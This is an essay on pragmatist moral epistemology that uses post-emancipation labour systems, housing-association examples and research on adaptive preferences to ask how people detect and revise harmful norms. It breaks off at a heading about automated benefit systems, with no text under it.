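Anderson writes that, on Dewey's view, even the best-confirmed value judgments hold only provisionally, because circumstances change, and so do the consequences of acting on a judgment. People can still follow provisional norms firmly. Suppose a pharmacist will not sell more than a certain dose of a drug. She holds this limit firmly because she doesn't reconsider it whenever a customer begs or shouts. She also holds it provisionally, since she will adopt a lower limit if researchers find that the dose is dangerous. Someone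 else may hold a norm weakly but dogmatically, breaking it whenever he is tempted and never asking whether it is a good norm.

In *The Construction Of Good*, Dewey called the test of consequences "more exacting" than fixed general rules. He said little about why, but one reason is that a manager with a fixed rule can say that he followed it and that the rest is not his concern. If he treats the rule as a hypothesis, he also has to find out what happened to the people he applied it to.

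Promises may seem to be an exception, since people might reasonably hesitate to rely on a friend who treats promise-keeping as a hypothesis. Whether they can trust him depends largely on when he is prepared to reconsider it. If he asks whether to keep each promise when it falls due, they are right not to trust him. But he may instead keep his promises without thinking about it, and only occasionally ask how the general practice works out. Dewey could recommend this, since he expected people to act mostly from habit. Such a friend may still be a little less dependable than someone who could never imagine breaking his word, and people may prefer to rely on the latter.

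In *The Construction Of Good*, Dewey wrote that people are too conservative to be likely to change their norms hastily, and that the greater danger is insisting on old standards until new conditions disrupt them by force. If the office managers had kept forbidding talk about pay, for example, somebody might eventually have leaked the whole payroll, and the employees would have learned one another's salaries with no explanation of how the firm had set them.

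## Free labour after slavery as a test of rival norms

The office and care home examples are invented, and real norms rarely get such clean tests. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) applied Dewey's method to the labour systems that Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried after slavery.

She treats these systems as experiments in living. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she explained that people who carry out such an experiment hold one another to a new set of moral expectations and find out whether they can live with it. Although nobody designed the labour systems as research, planters, officials and former slaves all had expectations about how people would work once nobody owned them, and those expectations could prove wrong.

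Anderson argues that people are more likely to correct their moral biases if everyone affected can help set up the experiment and interpret its results. She claims that in all three countries, former slaves won more freedom by taking part than many white abolitionists would have given them based on moral argument alone.

### What people expected of free labour

Supporters of emancipation favoured "free labour" but disagreed about what it meant. The historian Eric Foner writes in *Meaning of Freedom in the Age of Emancipation* (1994) that freedom has never been a fixed category and that people have always fought over its definition. Officials and many abolitionists thought former slaves should go on working on plantations, but for wages. Many former slaves thought they should decide for themselves whom to work for and for how long.

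People who hold these different norms will look for different results. Those who wanted wage labour on plantations expected exports to hold up, while those who wanted workers to choose for themselves could be content with much lower exports, so long as the workers preferred their new lives.

The historian Dexter Gabriel reports that the British colonial secretary, Edward Stanley, called emancipation a "mighty experiment" when he proposed it to Parliament in May 1833. Opponents predicted that plantation output would collapse. Emmer writes in *The Big Disappointment* that most abolitionists did not expect so many former slaves to leave the plantations. Many hoped that the former slaves would become independent small farmers or better-paid plantation workers. According to *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* (2020), other British abolitionists hoped freed people would become "peasants",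 by which they meant low-paid plantation labourers, an idea they had taken from slaveholders.

### The three trials

Slaves revolted in 1791 in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, and French commissioners abolished slavery there in 1793. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who dominated the colony's politics from 1798 to 1802, wanted to restore its economy. He forced field hands to work as semi-free cultivators on their old plantations (Klooster 2023). Kaisary sees two opposed ideas of freedom behind the colony's constitution of 1801, a conservative one drawn from practical politics and a radical one drawn from people's experience of the slave trade and the plantations. Later rulers also tried to revive the plantations. According to a review of Johnhenry Gonzalez's history *Maroon Nation* in The New York Review of Books, Haitians largely succeeded in resisting them.

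Louverture's policy suggests that people defined free labour as plantation labour for reasons besides racial prejudice. A ruler who needs export income has a motive to define it that way, even if he was once a slave.

British officials and abolitionists saw the Haitian Revolution as a chaotic and bloody catastrophe. *A New System of Restraint*, a paper on Jamaica after emancipation, says they concluded, as free Jamaicans did, that abolition had to be orderly and that former slaves should go on growing crops for export. Under the Abolition Act of 1833, only children of six and younger became free at once. Everyone else became an "apprentice" for four to six years, with field workers due to serve until 1840. Age of Revolutions' *Counter-Revolutionary Jamaica* (2017) explains that apprentices had to do the same work as before and could not move about freely, and that owners could still transfer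 them as property if their families stayed together. The apprentices protested that they had done this work all their lives and did not need training. Britain ended the scheme early, in 1838.

Planters still controlled the legislature, the courts and the police. In Jamaica and the other British sugar islands, they used this power to make it hard to earn a living outside the plantations, for example by evicting and jailing people who farmed land without title to it. Many former slaves left the plantations anyway. By 1860 half of Jamaica's plantations had failed, according to the University of Miami Libraries.

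In the United States, slaveholders had long claimed that slaves lived better than wage workers in the North. Gabriel (2023), in the *Introduction* to his book on British emancipation and American abolitionism, reports that the newspaper editor Horace Greeley and other Republicans took the British experiment as evidence that free labour was efficient. In March 1865 Congress created the Freedmen's Bureau to help 3.5 million people move from slavery to freedom. Jones, in *The Freedmen's Bureau*, writes that federal officials put great faith in annual labour contracts, which they expected to restart cotton growing and protect the workers.

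Some southern states passed Black Codes, laws that forced former slaves to sign contracts on terms close to slavery. Vagrancy laws made it a crime to be out of work, and people convicted under them could be leased out as labour. According to the Searchable Museum's *Visions of Freedom*, some of the Bureau's agents made planters offer fairer terms, while others used their position to get planters cheap workers.

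Some former slaves had started farms on land that white southerners had abandoned, but President Andrew Johnson removed them and gave the land back to its former owners. Schlager Group's *Sharecropper Contract* explains that many then had to work for white planters, sometimes for the people who had owned them. They refused to sign contracts to work in gangs, as slaves had done, and many agreed as a compromise to sharecropping, in which a family farmed its own plot and gave the landowner part of the crop.

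### One fall in output, two readings

Emmer writes that the opponents of abolition correctly predicted a fall in Caribbean plantation output. By Dewey's method they deserve credit for this, since their prediction was definite. But a norm also implies a prediction about whether the people concerned will approve of the consequences, and planters and former slaves judged the fall in output very differently.

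Planters complained that the former slaves were lazy, and Jamaica became a standard warning to reformers elsewhere. According to a summary of Handy in *Jamaican Peasants in Slavery, Semi-slavery and Freedom*, people used it to illustrate "the calamitous results of a prosperous peasantry". The outcome they described as a calamity included prosperity for the peasants.

Anderson discussed the planters' interpretation in a 2016 chapter. According to Tam's summary in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, whites took the fall in output and former slaves' refusal to work long hours as signs that black people were unfit for freedom. Anderson replies that former slaves had good reasons for both. They needed to grow food, recover from injuries and spend time with their families. Whites also admired a man who was his own boss, but did not recognise the same ambition in a former slave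 who left the plantation to farm for himself.

It is harder to tell whether the people who left were better off. Emmer writes that, on average, former slaves in the Caribbean neither became independent farmers nor raised their income and status as plantation workers.

The economist Christian Dippel and his colleagues reach a more hopeful result by comparing 14 British sugar islands between 1838 and 1913. Where it became easier to make a living outside the plantations, planters lost power, courts jailed fewer people, and agricultural wages rose, while fewer people worked in formal agriculture. An earlier version of the study, *The Rents From Trade and Coercive Institutions*, reports, for example, that the ratio of wages in the Virgin Islands to wages in Barbados grew to about 2.7 times its earlier level in 20 years.

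Both accounts may be right, because Emmer is describing an average, while Dippel and his colleagues are explaining differences between islands. Former slaves could have done well where leaving was easy and badly where it was not, with a disappointing average. But the comparison of islands does rule out using the number of plantation workers as a measure of success, because anyone using it would count rising wages and falling imprisonment as part of a failure.

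Income is an incomplete measure too, because a family may prefer its own plot to a better-paid job under an overseer. The number of people who stayed away from the plantations is some evidence of this preference. But planters were evicting and jailing these people's neighbours, and some might have chosen plantation work over farming if the pay and treatment had been decent. Their leaving is therefore better evidence against the planters' terms than for small farms.

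### How refusing work changed its terms

Anderson thinks that resistance to a norm is evidence about it. On the podcast she points out that slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south to be enslaved. Slaveholders had written volumes arguing that their slaves were content, and the direction of escape is strong evidence against that claim. She adds that one or two people objecting to slavery would show little, but hundreds of thousands organising against it would be very strong evidence that people cannot accept it.

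After emancipation, former slaves resisted by refusing particular kinds of work. Freedmen's Bureau officials assumed that a worker was free if he had signed a contract and received wages. Former slaves who refused to work in gangs also wanted some control over the working day, and planters who needed a crop had to concede some of that control. In Jamaica and Haiti, people who left the plantations were claiming that a free worker may also refuse plantation work altogether.

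Anderson cites Nicolas de Condorcet, a philosopher of the French Enlightenment who opposed slavery, to show what moral argument alone might have produced. Condorcet believed that slaves had the same rights as anyone else, but he wanted to free them gradually, over decades. According to Tam's summary, he imagined that slaves freed at once would take revenge on their masters and that the plantations would collapse. He saw no such need for delay when he argued for women's equal rights, and Anderson concludes that he was biased. The example supports her case, but other abolitionists used moral argument to reach the conclusion that slaves should be freed immediately, so moral argument as such was not at fault.

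Anderson claims only that the freed people's resistance partly corrected whites' racist beliefs, and even this may overstate the change. Planters can make concessions without learning anything about right and wrong. A planter who offers family plots because nobody will work in a gang has learned what workers will refuse, but he may still think that they are lazy and that he has given in to them. Many Jamaican planters blamed the people who left.

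Sharecroppers also gained much less than they had wanted. They worked in families instead of gangs, but on someone else's land, and some had recently had farms of their own.

### What else could explain the results

Anyone who treats these events as an experiment has to separate the effects of free labour from those of other changes at the time. In the British islands the price of sugar was falling, so some plantations would have failed even if every former slave had stayed. *The Rents From Trade and Coercive Institutions* argues that as sugar earned planters less, they had less money to spend on coercion and less to gain from it, and wages rose. Someone who simply compared wages before and after emancipation might therefore attribute to freedom a rise that was due to the sugar market.

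Tariffs matter for the same reason. British import duties had long protected West Indian sugar from foreign competition. From 1846 Parliament gradually removed this protection, and planters had to compete with sugar grown by slaves in Cuba and Brazil. Planters had complained of ruin even when they had slaves and a protected market, so some of the later failures probably had older causes. In a dissertation on Jamaica, Griffith-Hughes (2003) puts much of the blame on the planters' own conduct and on Britain's reluctance to intervene.

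Land is the easiest of these causes to study because islands differed in how much of it the planters did not control. Dippel and his colleagues used differences that did not depend on the planters' choices, which is about as close to random assignment as anyone can come here. Their result is good evidence that workers earn more when they can leave. It does not show which idea of free labour was better, because a planter could accept the result and still care only about sugar production.

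Neither idea of free labour had a fair trial, because vagrancy laws and evictions interfered. Outings with an escort were likewise not properly tested if no escort was available. Defenders of plantation wage labour could say that honest contracts would have kept people on the plantations. Defenders of independent farming could say that the former slaves needed secure land, and that Johnson took away what they had.

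Three countries are also a small sample. In an online discussion of another of Anderson's papers, *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices*, a commenter complained that she had drawn "ridiculously strong conclusions" from the end of slavery in a single country. *The Quest for Free Labor* partly addresses this complaint by covering three. But the three trials were not independent. British officials designed apprenticeship with Haiti in mind, and American Republicans drew on what they had heard from the British islands, so a misreading of one trial could affect the next.

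Hindsight makes the results look clearer than they were. Modern readers already believe that former slaves were entitled to leave, so they see the fall in sugar exports as a by-product of freedom. People at the time disagreed about what the same reports showed. Greeley saw the British experiment as proof that free labour was efficient, while others cited it as a disaster.

### Whether calling it progress begs the question

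Anderson calls the abolition of slavery "unequivocal moral progress". Hardly anyone would now disagree, but a critic can ask how the experiments support her claim. If she counts their results as progress because people became freer, she is assuming one of the norms the experiments were supposed to test. By the same reasoning, a planter could measure the results by exports and conclude that things had got worse.

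Anderson (2023) raises this problem herself in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*. She proposes evaluating how people came to change a norm, instead of starting from whether we prefer the new one. If they changed it because they learned something, we have reason to believe the change was for the better. She names two processes of this kind, reducing bias and carrying out experiments in living.

On the podcast, Anderson compares bias reduction to double-blind drug trials, in which neither the patients nor the researchers know who is getting the real drug. People have reason to trust such a trial more than an unblinded one before they know the result. The conclusion may still be false, and she accepts that moral conclusions may be too.

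The critic may reply that Anderson has only replaced one disagreement with another, because people also disagree about who is biased. Planters could say that former slaves were hardly impartial, since they wanted land and shorter hours. Anderson answers that unaccountable power is a special source of bias. People who can enforce their wishes without answering for them easily come to think that whatever they want is right, whereas former slaves met resistance to nearly everything they asked for. Some biases also show up as double standards, such as Condorcet's different timetables for women and for slaves. An observer can spot these without first deciding whether slavery is wrong. If a planter defends a double standard by saying that black people cannot manage their own affairs, he is making a factual claim that people can check by looking at how former slaves run their farms.

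Anderson's test depends on one moral premise, that everyone who has to live under a norm should have a say in judging it. She holds that principles of right and wrong are those that everyone could agree to live by. The test begs the question against a slaveholder who thought that slaves' opinions counted for nothing, because he would reject the premise. But the slaveholders Anderson describes insisted that their slaves were content. This would have been irrelevant if the slaves' own view of their lives did not matter, so these slaveholders had already relied on the premise, and she can use it against them.

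Anderson's test can also count against a change. Johnson ended the experiment by returning the land to its former owners. He did so because he had the power to, not because of anything people had learned from how the farms were doing. The test gives no reason to call this progress, so it is more than a way of approving whatever happened.

Anderson's approach is less useful when things improve for reasons unrelated to learning. If planters in the British islands used less coercion because sugar had become less profitable, workers gained even though no one had corrected a bias. Anderson can reply that learning is evidence of progress but not required for it. She then has to judge the higher wages and emptier jails directly, however, and the critic will ask again which norm she is using.

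Tam raises a different difficulty, about Anderson's claim that the campaign behind Britain's 1807 abolition of the slave trade corrected the biases of the powerful. Tam answers that most of the campaigners were white Britons and that slaves did not take part on equal terms. Slaves had rebelled throughout history, so their resistance cannot by itself explain why the campaign succeeded in the twenty years after 1787. Tam also argues that the British public already knew slavery was wrong. People went along with the trade because it was socially accepted, and they turned against it when campaigners persuaded them that it disgraced the nation.

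Anderson's account of the labour systems holds up fairly well against this objection, because former slaves took a direct part in those systems whenever they turned down a contract or left a plantation. They also had a larger part in ending slavery than in ending the trade. In December 1831 tens of thousands of Jamaican slaves stopped work, and Stanley brought emancipation before Parliament less than a year and a half later. But if Tam is right about 1807, people can know for years that a norm is wrong and keep following it because everyone else does. When they stop, they may have learned only that others are ready to stop too, without learning anything new about slavery.

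## What the people who live under a norm must be able to do

People can know that a norm does harm and still have no way to change it. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), Dewey discussed whether ordinary citizens could govern a large industrial society and what they could tell its experts. He wrote that the man who wears a shoe "knows best that it pinches and where it pinches", even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it.

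### The wearer and the shoemaker

Dewey was replying to Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who doubted that citizens could understand public affairs well enough to direct them. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), Lippmann compared the private citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row, who knows he should follow the play but can hardly stay awake. People have to earn a living, and they learn about most public questions at second hand. Lippmann wanted trained investigators to supply officials with facts. The public would step in only when the people directly involved could not settle a dispute, and only to support one side.

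Dewey agreed with much of this and acknowledged his debt to Lippmann. He too thought that investigating social conditions was work for experts. But he denied that experts could decide policy on their own, because as they became more of a separate class, they would know less about the needs they were supposed to serve. He added that experts are best at technical work such as carrying out a policy, which assumes that someone has already chosen a good one.

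Dewey also thought the argument for expert rule undermined itself. If the public were as ignorant and fickle as supporters of expert rule claimed, people would be unlikely to accept government by intellectuals. The experts would need a powerful ally, either business, which would use them for its own purposes, or the public, which would want a share in government in return.

Dewey thought elections were useful partly because they make people discuss their troubles before they vote. In his view, citizens must be able to judge how experts' findings bear on their common concerns, but they don't have to be able to do the research themselves. He thought nobody could tell how well citizens would judge until facts replaced secrecy and propaganda.

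The comparison with the shoe works best for harms that people can feel. Parents can't see lead in a glass of water, and a chemist may find it long before anyone connects it with a child's trouble at school. Lippmann's doubts are justified in such cases. But the chemist still has to ask the family whether they would rather use a filter for years or move out for a month while someone replaces the pipes.

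### Detecting, attributing and revising

People register a norm's failure when they notice the harm it does, attribute that harm to the norm, and revise the norm in response.

An imaginary housing association with 10,000 tenants makes only urgent repairs for anyone who owes rent, because its managers expect this rule to encourage prompt payment. One tenant is two months behind. Her son's bedroom has mould, and he coughs all winter.

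Someone detects the harm when she recognises that the boy has more than an ordinary cold. She attributes the harm to the rule when she traces the cough to the mould, and the mould to a repair that the association refused to make. The managers then have to change the rule because it harms families like his. If they drop it only because their new accounting software can't apply it, the boy will get his repair, but the managers won't have recognised that the rule failed. They may well bring it back when the software improves.

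Different people may do different parts of this. A doctor may treat dozens of coughing children without having heard of the rule. The mother may know exactly what is wrong but be unable to make anyone act. So besides the freedom to complain, people need several things before they complain and at least one afterwards.

### Noticing the harm and finding its cause

Some of the people who judge a norm must live with its results. The managers can read a report about damp in a room, but they don't sleep there. People who have not suffered a harm may also misdescribe it. As Tam summarises Anderson's history, white abolitionists tended to see slavery as a matter of cruelty and material want, which called for sympathy and protection. Black abolitionists corrected them by demanding full political and legal rights. If the people who vouch for a norm can quote its average results but can't describe an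 ordinary day under it, that suggests nobody who has lived under it is helping to judge it.

People also need to know that things could be different. In *Women and Human Development*, Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who worked at a brick kiln. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma did not protest, because she took this to be how things were and would remain. Knowing of alternatives also helps people find causes, which they usually do by comparing cases. If every landlord in town had the same rule about repairs, the mother might blame the mould on the climate.

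People who know of no alternative may describe their conditions accurately, but in the tone they would use about the weather. Someone who knows that other places are better but has concluded that she will never get there can easily sound the same. Nussbaum thinks Jayamma lacked even the sense that anyone was wronging her. An outsider could check this by asking Jayamma what she would think of a kiln that paid men and women equally. If she could say at once what was fair about it, she would have already known what was missing and lacked only the means to get it.

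Some harms are hard to report because there is no word for them. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the British philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s. A professor there repeatedly groped her and pressed himself against her. She developed pains from the stress and resigned after asking for a transfer and not getting one. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had to explain why she had left, and could only put "personal reasons". The office turned her down. Later she told a group of women what had happened, and they found that nearly all of them had had similar experiences. They decided to call it "sexual harassment".

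Fricker calls Wood's disadvantage hermeneutical injustice, meaning that people lack the shared concepts to make sense of an experience because those who have it have had little part in forming such concepts. Critics have replied that women like Wood understood well enough what was happening to them, and that the officials didn't. The reply seems right about many cases, and it fits Luntley's point that a person can have a problem before her community has a word for it. But Wood still needed a word that the benefits office would accept. When people lack such a word, their reports end up under headings such as "personal" or "other", or they see a doctor about a sore neck. Another sign that the word is missing is how quickly they recognise the harm once somebody describes it.

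### Speaking and being believed

The mother in the damp flat owes two months' rent, and the association could evict her. If she complains about the repairs rule, she draws attention to her debt. She may reasonably decide to buy mould-resistant paint and say nothing.

Fear of reprisal is fairly easy to detect from outside, because people speak more freely when they are safe from it. If tenants are afraid, former tenants will complain about things that present tenants never mention, and anonymous answers will be more critical than signed ones. If the association asked former and present tenants the same questions and found no difference, it would have some reason to think that its tenants were not afraid. However, tenants who distrust the association may also doubt that its anonymous forms are anonymous.

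Those who do speak need others to believe them. Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of a prejudice about the kind of person she is. One of her examples is the trial of Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Robinson, a black man in 1930s Alabama, is accused of raping a white woman. The evidence shows that he could hardly have done it, but the jurors convict him because they cannot bring themselves to take a black man's word against a white woman's.

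Prejudice of this kind stops people from recognizing the cause of a harm even when someone has told them what it is. A manager who thinks tenants in arrears are irresponsible will assume the mother never opens a window. Benefits staff who assume claimants cheat will treat a true complaint as one more attempt to cheat. Whites made a similar mistake when they blamed laziness for freed people's refusal to work long hours.

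An institution can check its own files for complaints it discounted because of who made them. If the association ignored three letters from the mother but sent a plumber after her doctor wrote once with the same facts, the managers were responding to who had written. One such case proves little, since the doctor may know more about mould. The evidence is stronger if tenants in arrears usually need a professional to write for them and other tenants don't.

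Some people cannot do these things themselves. A care home resident with severe dementia may be unable to say how the escort rule affects her, so someone who knows her has to watch for signs of distress and speak on her behalf. This is riskier than hearing from her directly, especially if that person also works for the home.

### Why argument needs power behind it

Even if the managers believe the mother and understand that the rule made her son ill, they may keep the rule because it brings in rent. The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought Dewey had no answer to this. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), he criticised Dewey for blaming social injustice on ignorance and expecting better social science to cure it. Niebuhr thought privileged groups resist change mainly because they profit from things as they are. In his view, they use their intelligence to defend their privileges,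 so better arguments will not persuade them to give these up, and those they harm have to use power against them.

Niebuhr also meant nonviolent pressure. He recommended that black Americans boycott stores that sold to them but would not employ them, and banks that would not lend to them. Anderson later drew a similar conclusion from the civil rights movement. In a passage that Tam quotes, she writes that the powerful "won't really listen to reason" until they can no longer routinely enforce what they want. By Tam's account, the boycotts and demonstrations disrupted the lives of southern whites until the authorities negotiated.

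Dewey had seen part of this before Niebuhr wrote. In 1927 he insisted that people must inform experts of their needs in ways "which force the administrative specialists to take account" of those needs. Otherwise, he thought, government by experts would be an oligarchy run for the few. In a 1934 reply to Niebuhr in *The New Republic*, he conceded the main point, that intelligence has no power by itself and gains it only by combining with other forces, such as people's wants and interests. But Dewey said much more about how people should inquire than about how powerless people might gain power.

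People have this kind of power, or leverage, when those who ignore them stand to lose something. Tenants can vote the managers out if the association is a cooperative, withhold rent together, sue, or move. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, the economist Amartya Sen (1987) explains why being able to leave matters. He treats a household as a group of people who gain by cooperating but disagree about how to divide the gains. Each person has a fallback position, which is how well she would fare if cooperation broke down. Other things equal, the worse her fallback, the worse the arrangement she will accept. A tenant who could rent elsewhere next week can therefore get a repair that the mother, who would be homeless if she left, cannot.

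Sen adds that a bad bargain weakens a person's position in the next one. A woman who agrees to stay at home gains no job skills or earnings. She would be worse off if the marriage ended, so she has to accept worse terms again later. A norm can take away the bargaining power people need to change it. The association's rule has this effect if the mother misses work to care for her son and falls further behind with the rent.

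Tenants with enough leverage to make the managers answer them may still be wrong. They could force the association to give up a good rule or keep a bad one that suits them. Dewey would reply that the managers should still investigate what the tenants say and judge it by its consequences. Niebuhr would ask who will make the managers investigate if the tenants without leverage are right. The best available answer is to spread leverage widely. For instance, an independent tribunal lets a single tenant compel a hearing without enough supporters for a rent strike.

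Argument can also work on people who have leverage but no stake in the norm. The British campaign against the slave trade persuaded people who could petition Parliament, as slaves in the colonies could not. Niebuhr's claim therefore holds best for arguments addressed to the people who benefit from a norm. When nobody has enough leverage, managers will probably record complaints accurately and discuss them in meetings but leave the rule unchanged.

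### Why the number of complaints can mislead

Institutions often judge their norms by how many people complain. Suppose the association compares two of its rules this way. Norm A, which bars repairs for tenants who owe rent, harms 20 per cent of the 10,000 tenants, and hardly any of those harmed dare to complain. Norm B, which allows each household one parking space, harms 2 per cent, mostly couples who need two cars for work. They are used to writing letters and have nothing to fear from the association.

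| | Norm A: no repairs for tenants who owe rent | Norm B: one parking space per household |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tenants harmed | 20% | 2% |
| Tenants harmed | 2,000 | 200 |
| Share of those harmed who complain | 1% | 30% |
| Complaints | 20 | 60 |
| Expected number harmed in a random sample of 400 | 80 | 8 |

The parking rule draws three times as many complaints as the repairs rule, but the repairs rule harms ten times as many people. If the managers have time to review only one rule, they will wrongly choose the parking rule.

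The number of complaints is the number of tenants, times the share the rule harms, times the share of harmed tenants who complain. Here the share harmed is 10 times as large under Norm A, but the share of harmed tenants who complain is 30 times as large under Norm B, so Norm B draws more complaints even though it harms a smaller share of tenants. This will happen whenever the more harmful norm has the lower complaint rate and the complaint rates differ by a larger factor than the shares harmed. Large differences in complaint rates are likely if the things that expose people to harm, such as debt, also make them afraid to speak.

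Changes in the number of complaints over time can also mislead. Suppose the association promises never to evict anyone for complaining, and the share of harmed tenants who complain about Norm A rises from 1 to 5 per cent. Complaints rise from 20 to 100, even though Norm A is doing as much harm as before. A manager who watches only the total will think things have become much worse.

The managers would do better to interview 400 randomly chosen tenants about both rules. They should expect to find about 80 harmed by the repairs rule and about 8 harmed by the parking rule. Chance will affect these numbers, but not enough to matter. The first would fall between 64 and 96 in about 95 samples out of 100, and the second would nearly always fall between 3 and 14. The managers could also compare the interviews with the complaints to estimate how many harmed tenants stay silent. If 80 of the 400 report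 harm from the repairs rule, the rule harms about 2,000 tenants in all, so 20 complaints would mean that only about one in 100 of them has complained.

The comparison assumes that tenants recognise the harm and admit it to an interviewer. Even if everyone harmed by the parking rule says so, the managers will still rank the two rules correctly as long as more than one in ten of those harmed by the repairs rule admits it. An interviewer who works for the association may not get even that many admissions, and tenants in arrears may not open the door to her. So the managers should send outsiders who don't record names, follow up with people who don't answer, and ask to see the bedrooms.

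Counting the people harmed also leaves out how badly each one suffers. A rule that caused 20 deaths would be worse than one that inconvenienced 2,000 drivers. So the 20 complaints about repairs are worth reading as well as counting, because a single letter about a boy's lungs may be enough reason to look into the rule.

### People who have stopped minding

The interviews would miss the harm if tenants in damp flats no longer thought anything was wrong. Their preferences would have become adaptive. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains one form of this, which the philosopher Jon Elster described in 1983 and called sour grapes. A fox that cannot reach some grapes comes to believe they are sour and stops wanting them. This change happens unconsciously, without deliberation, and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Elster described only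 this process and did not address whether the fox would be better off with the grapes.

Sen argued that it makes sense for people who are badly off by any reasonable standard to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible, since this saves them from constant disappointment. But a person who is underfed and overworked remains so even if she is content. Sen thought that severe inequalities often last because the people at the bottom come to accept them as legitimate, and he warned against treating the absence of protest as a sign that there is no inequality.

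Sen considered an objection from observers of rural India, who reported that a woman there who was asked about her personal welfare might find the question unintelligible or answer by describing how her family was doing. Some concluded that the idea of personal welfare did not apply in such a society. Sen answered that these perceptions vary within the society and can change quickly when women take paid work or become politically active. He added that an undernourished woman is ill whether or not she has a view about her welfare, and that if women get less food and medical care than men, caring only about the family as a whole would keep things that way.

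Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, while fewer than 3 per cent of the widows did. Sen doubted that the widows were so much healthier, since they were among the most deprived people in Bengal. He concluded that they had come to expect so little that they did not report poor health.

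The difference is very large, but the survey recorded only what people said. A widow may have known she was unwell but not wanted to tell a stranger, in which case her preferences had not changed. The famine may also have killed more of the frailest widows, leaving the healthier ones to answer. To tell whether the widows were wrong about their health, someone would have had to examine them.

Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, used a survey in which people both reported their illnesses and took diagnostic tests. The reports substantially understated how many people had high blood pressure or lung disease. Because the tests and the reports came from the same people, this is better evidence that self-reports miss harm. It is weaker evidence of adaptation, since high blood pressure usually has no symptoms and a person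 who does not report it has probably never been diagnosed by a doctor.

The same problem affects comparisons between rich and poor. According to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, wealthier Indians report more illness than poorer ones, although death rates suggest that the poor are sicker. Poor people may have come to regard bad health as normal, but wealthier people also see more doctors and so learn of more illnesses. In *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, Chen and Mahal (2010) used disability and other objective indicators alongside people's own ratings to try to separate how people rate their health from how healthy they are. They found that the region a woman lives in affects how she perceives her health. So expectations seem to affect people's answers, but differently from place to place.

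Later studies of widows do not repeat the 1944 result. *Morbidity Patterns and Health Care Seeking Behavior among Older Widows in India* (Agrawal and Keshri, 2014) found that illness was 13 per cent more common among older widows than among older widowers in a 2004 national survey. If widows were once silent about their health, they no longer were by 2004. The two surveys covered very different people, so they cannot show when or why this changed.

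Death rates provide a check that does not depend on what people report. In *Widow and Widower Mortality in India*, Reed, Hossain and colleagues followed people for seven years from 2004–2005. Between the ages of 25 and 59, widows and widowers were both more likely to die than married people, by similar amounts. Over the age of 60, widowhood made no difference to mortality. So when widows report less illness than widowers, we cannot assume that they are in worse health. We can infer little from this study about Bengal after a famine, but it shows why someone needs to check both sides of the comparison.

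People still disagree about how useful self-reports of health are. The paper *In general, how do you feel today?* contrasts Sen's view that they mislead with the view that they are valuable in themselves, because how people perceive their health affects what they do about it. Both views can be true, since a woman's rating of her own health may predict whether she will see a doctor but be useless for estimating how many women have lung disease.

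Sen also compared the numbers of living women and men. Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men in the 1980s, while poorer countries as a whole had 97. If India had had the same ratio as Africa, it would have had about 30 million more women. Differences in care and neglect help to explain the gap. A satisfaction survey could not have revealed this harm, because the people who suffered most from it were dead. The norms responsible cannot be identified from these ratios alone, so Sen compared regions and noted that women fared worse in parts of India where few of them earned money outside the home.

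The evidence shows that people's reports can miss serious harm, and that ignorance and fear explain some of these omissions. It is less clear how often people have really stopped wanting something better. Anyone checking a norm can allow for all three possibilities by measuring what she can without asking people, such as damp, weight or deaths, and investigating when the measurements and the reports disagree.

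### When a trial changes its judges

Dewey expected people to value things differently after trying them, which was his best reply to Stevenson. But if people can learn what is good from a trial, they can also learn to put up with something bad.

In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, Nussbaum talked with women who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme came to the village, they had apparently felt no anger about this and had not thought of themselves as malnourished. After learning from the programme, they kept flies off their food, washed more often, and protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They were also much more discontented. An official who judged the programme by satisfaction would have counted it as a failure.

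Critics of such programmes ask what right outsiders have to tell these women what to want, and whether this is just brainwashing. Nussbaum answers that it is a mistake to give every existing preference equal weight, because that would mean the women did not need clean water as long as they were not asking for it. It is also a mistake, she argues, to ignore what people want and rely entirely on an independent argument about what is good, because then it would be irrelevant that the women liked the changes and would not have gone back.

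Nussbaum starts from a philosophical account of what people should be able to do and be, and gives desire a supporting role. Dewey could use her list as a set of hypotheses, but he would have to give the women's verdict more weight than she does, so he has more reason to worry that the programme had shaped that verdict.

Asking people whether they would go back is not a sufficient test, because those who have adapted to a bad norm may not want to go back either. In the care home, a resident who has spent three months indoors may say that she no longer cares for walks. She and the women in Andhra Pradesh have all changed their minds during a trial, and all of them may be sincere.

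The women changed their minds after learning that flies and dirty water make people ill, which is true and which anyone can check. The resident may have learned nothing about walks except that she could no longer take them. Sour grapes is a likely explanation when a person stops wanting something soon after losing the chance of it, but it doesn't explain why someone would want more after gaining new options.

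This is still not conclusive, because some adaptation is reasonable. A woman who loses her sight may give up painting, take up the piano, and come to love it. She has adapted her preferences to her circumstances, but nobody should tell her that her enjoyment of music is a mistake. The resident, too, may have discovered that she likes reading by the window. But the managers can withdraw the escort rule, whereas the blind woman cannot get her sight back.

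The managers could therefore test the resident's contentment by offering her the walks again. If she puts on her coat the same afternoon, she had only resigned herself to staying in. If she still prefers her book after a few weeks of being free to go out whenever she likes, her preference deserves more trust. The managers should make the offer soon, while she is still strong enough to accept it.

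## Two automated benefit systems that missed their own failure

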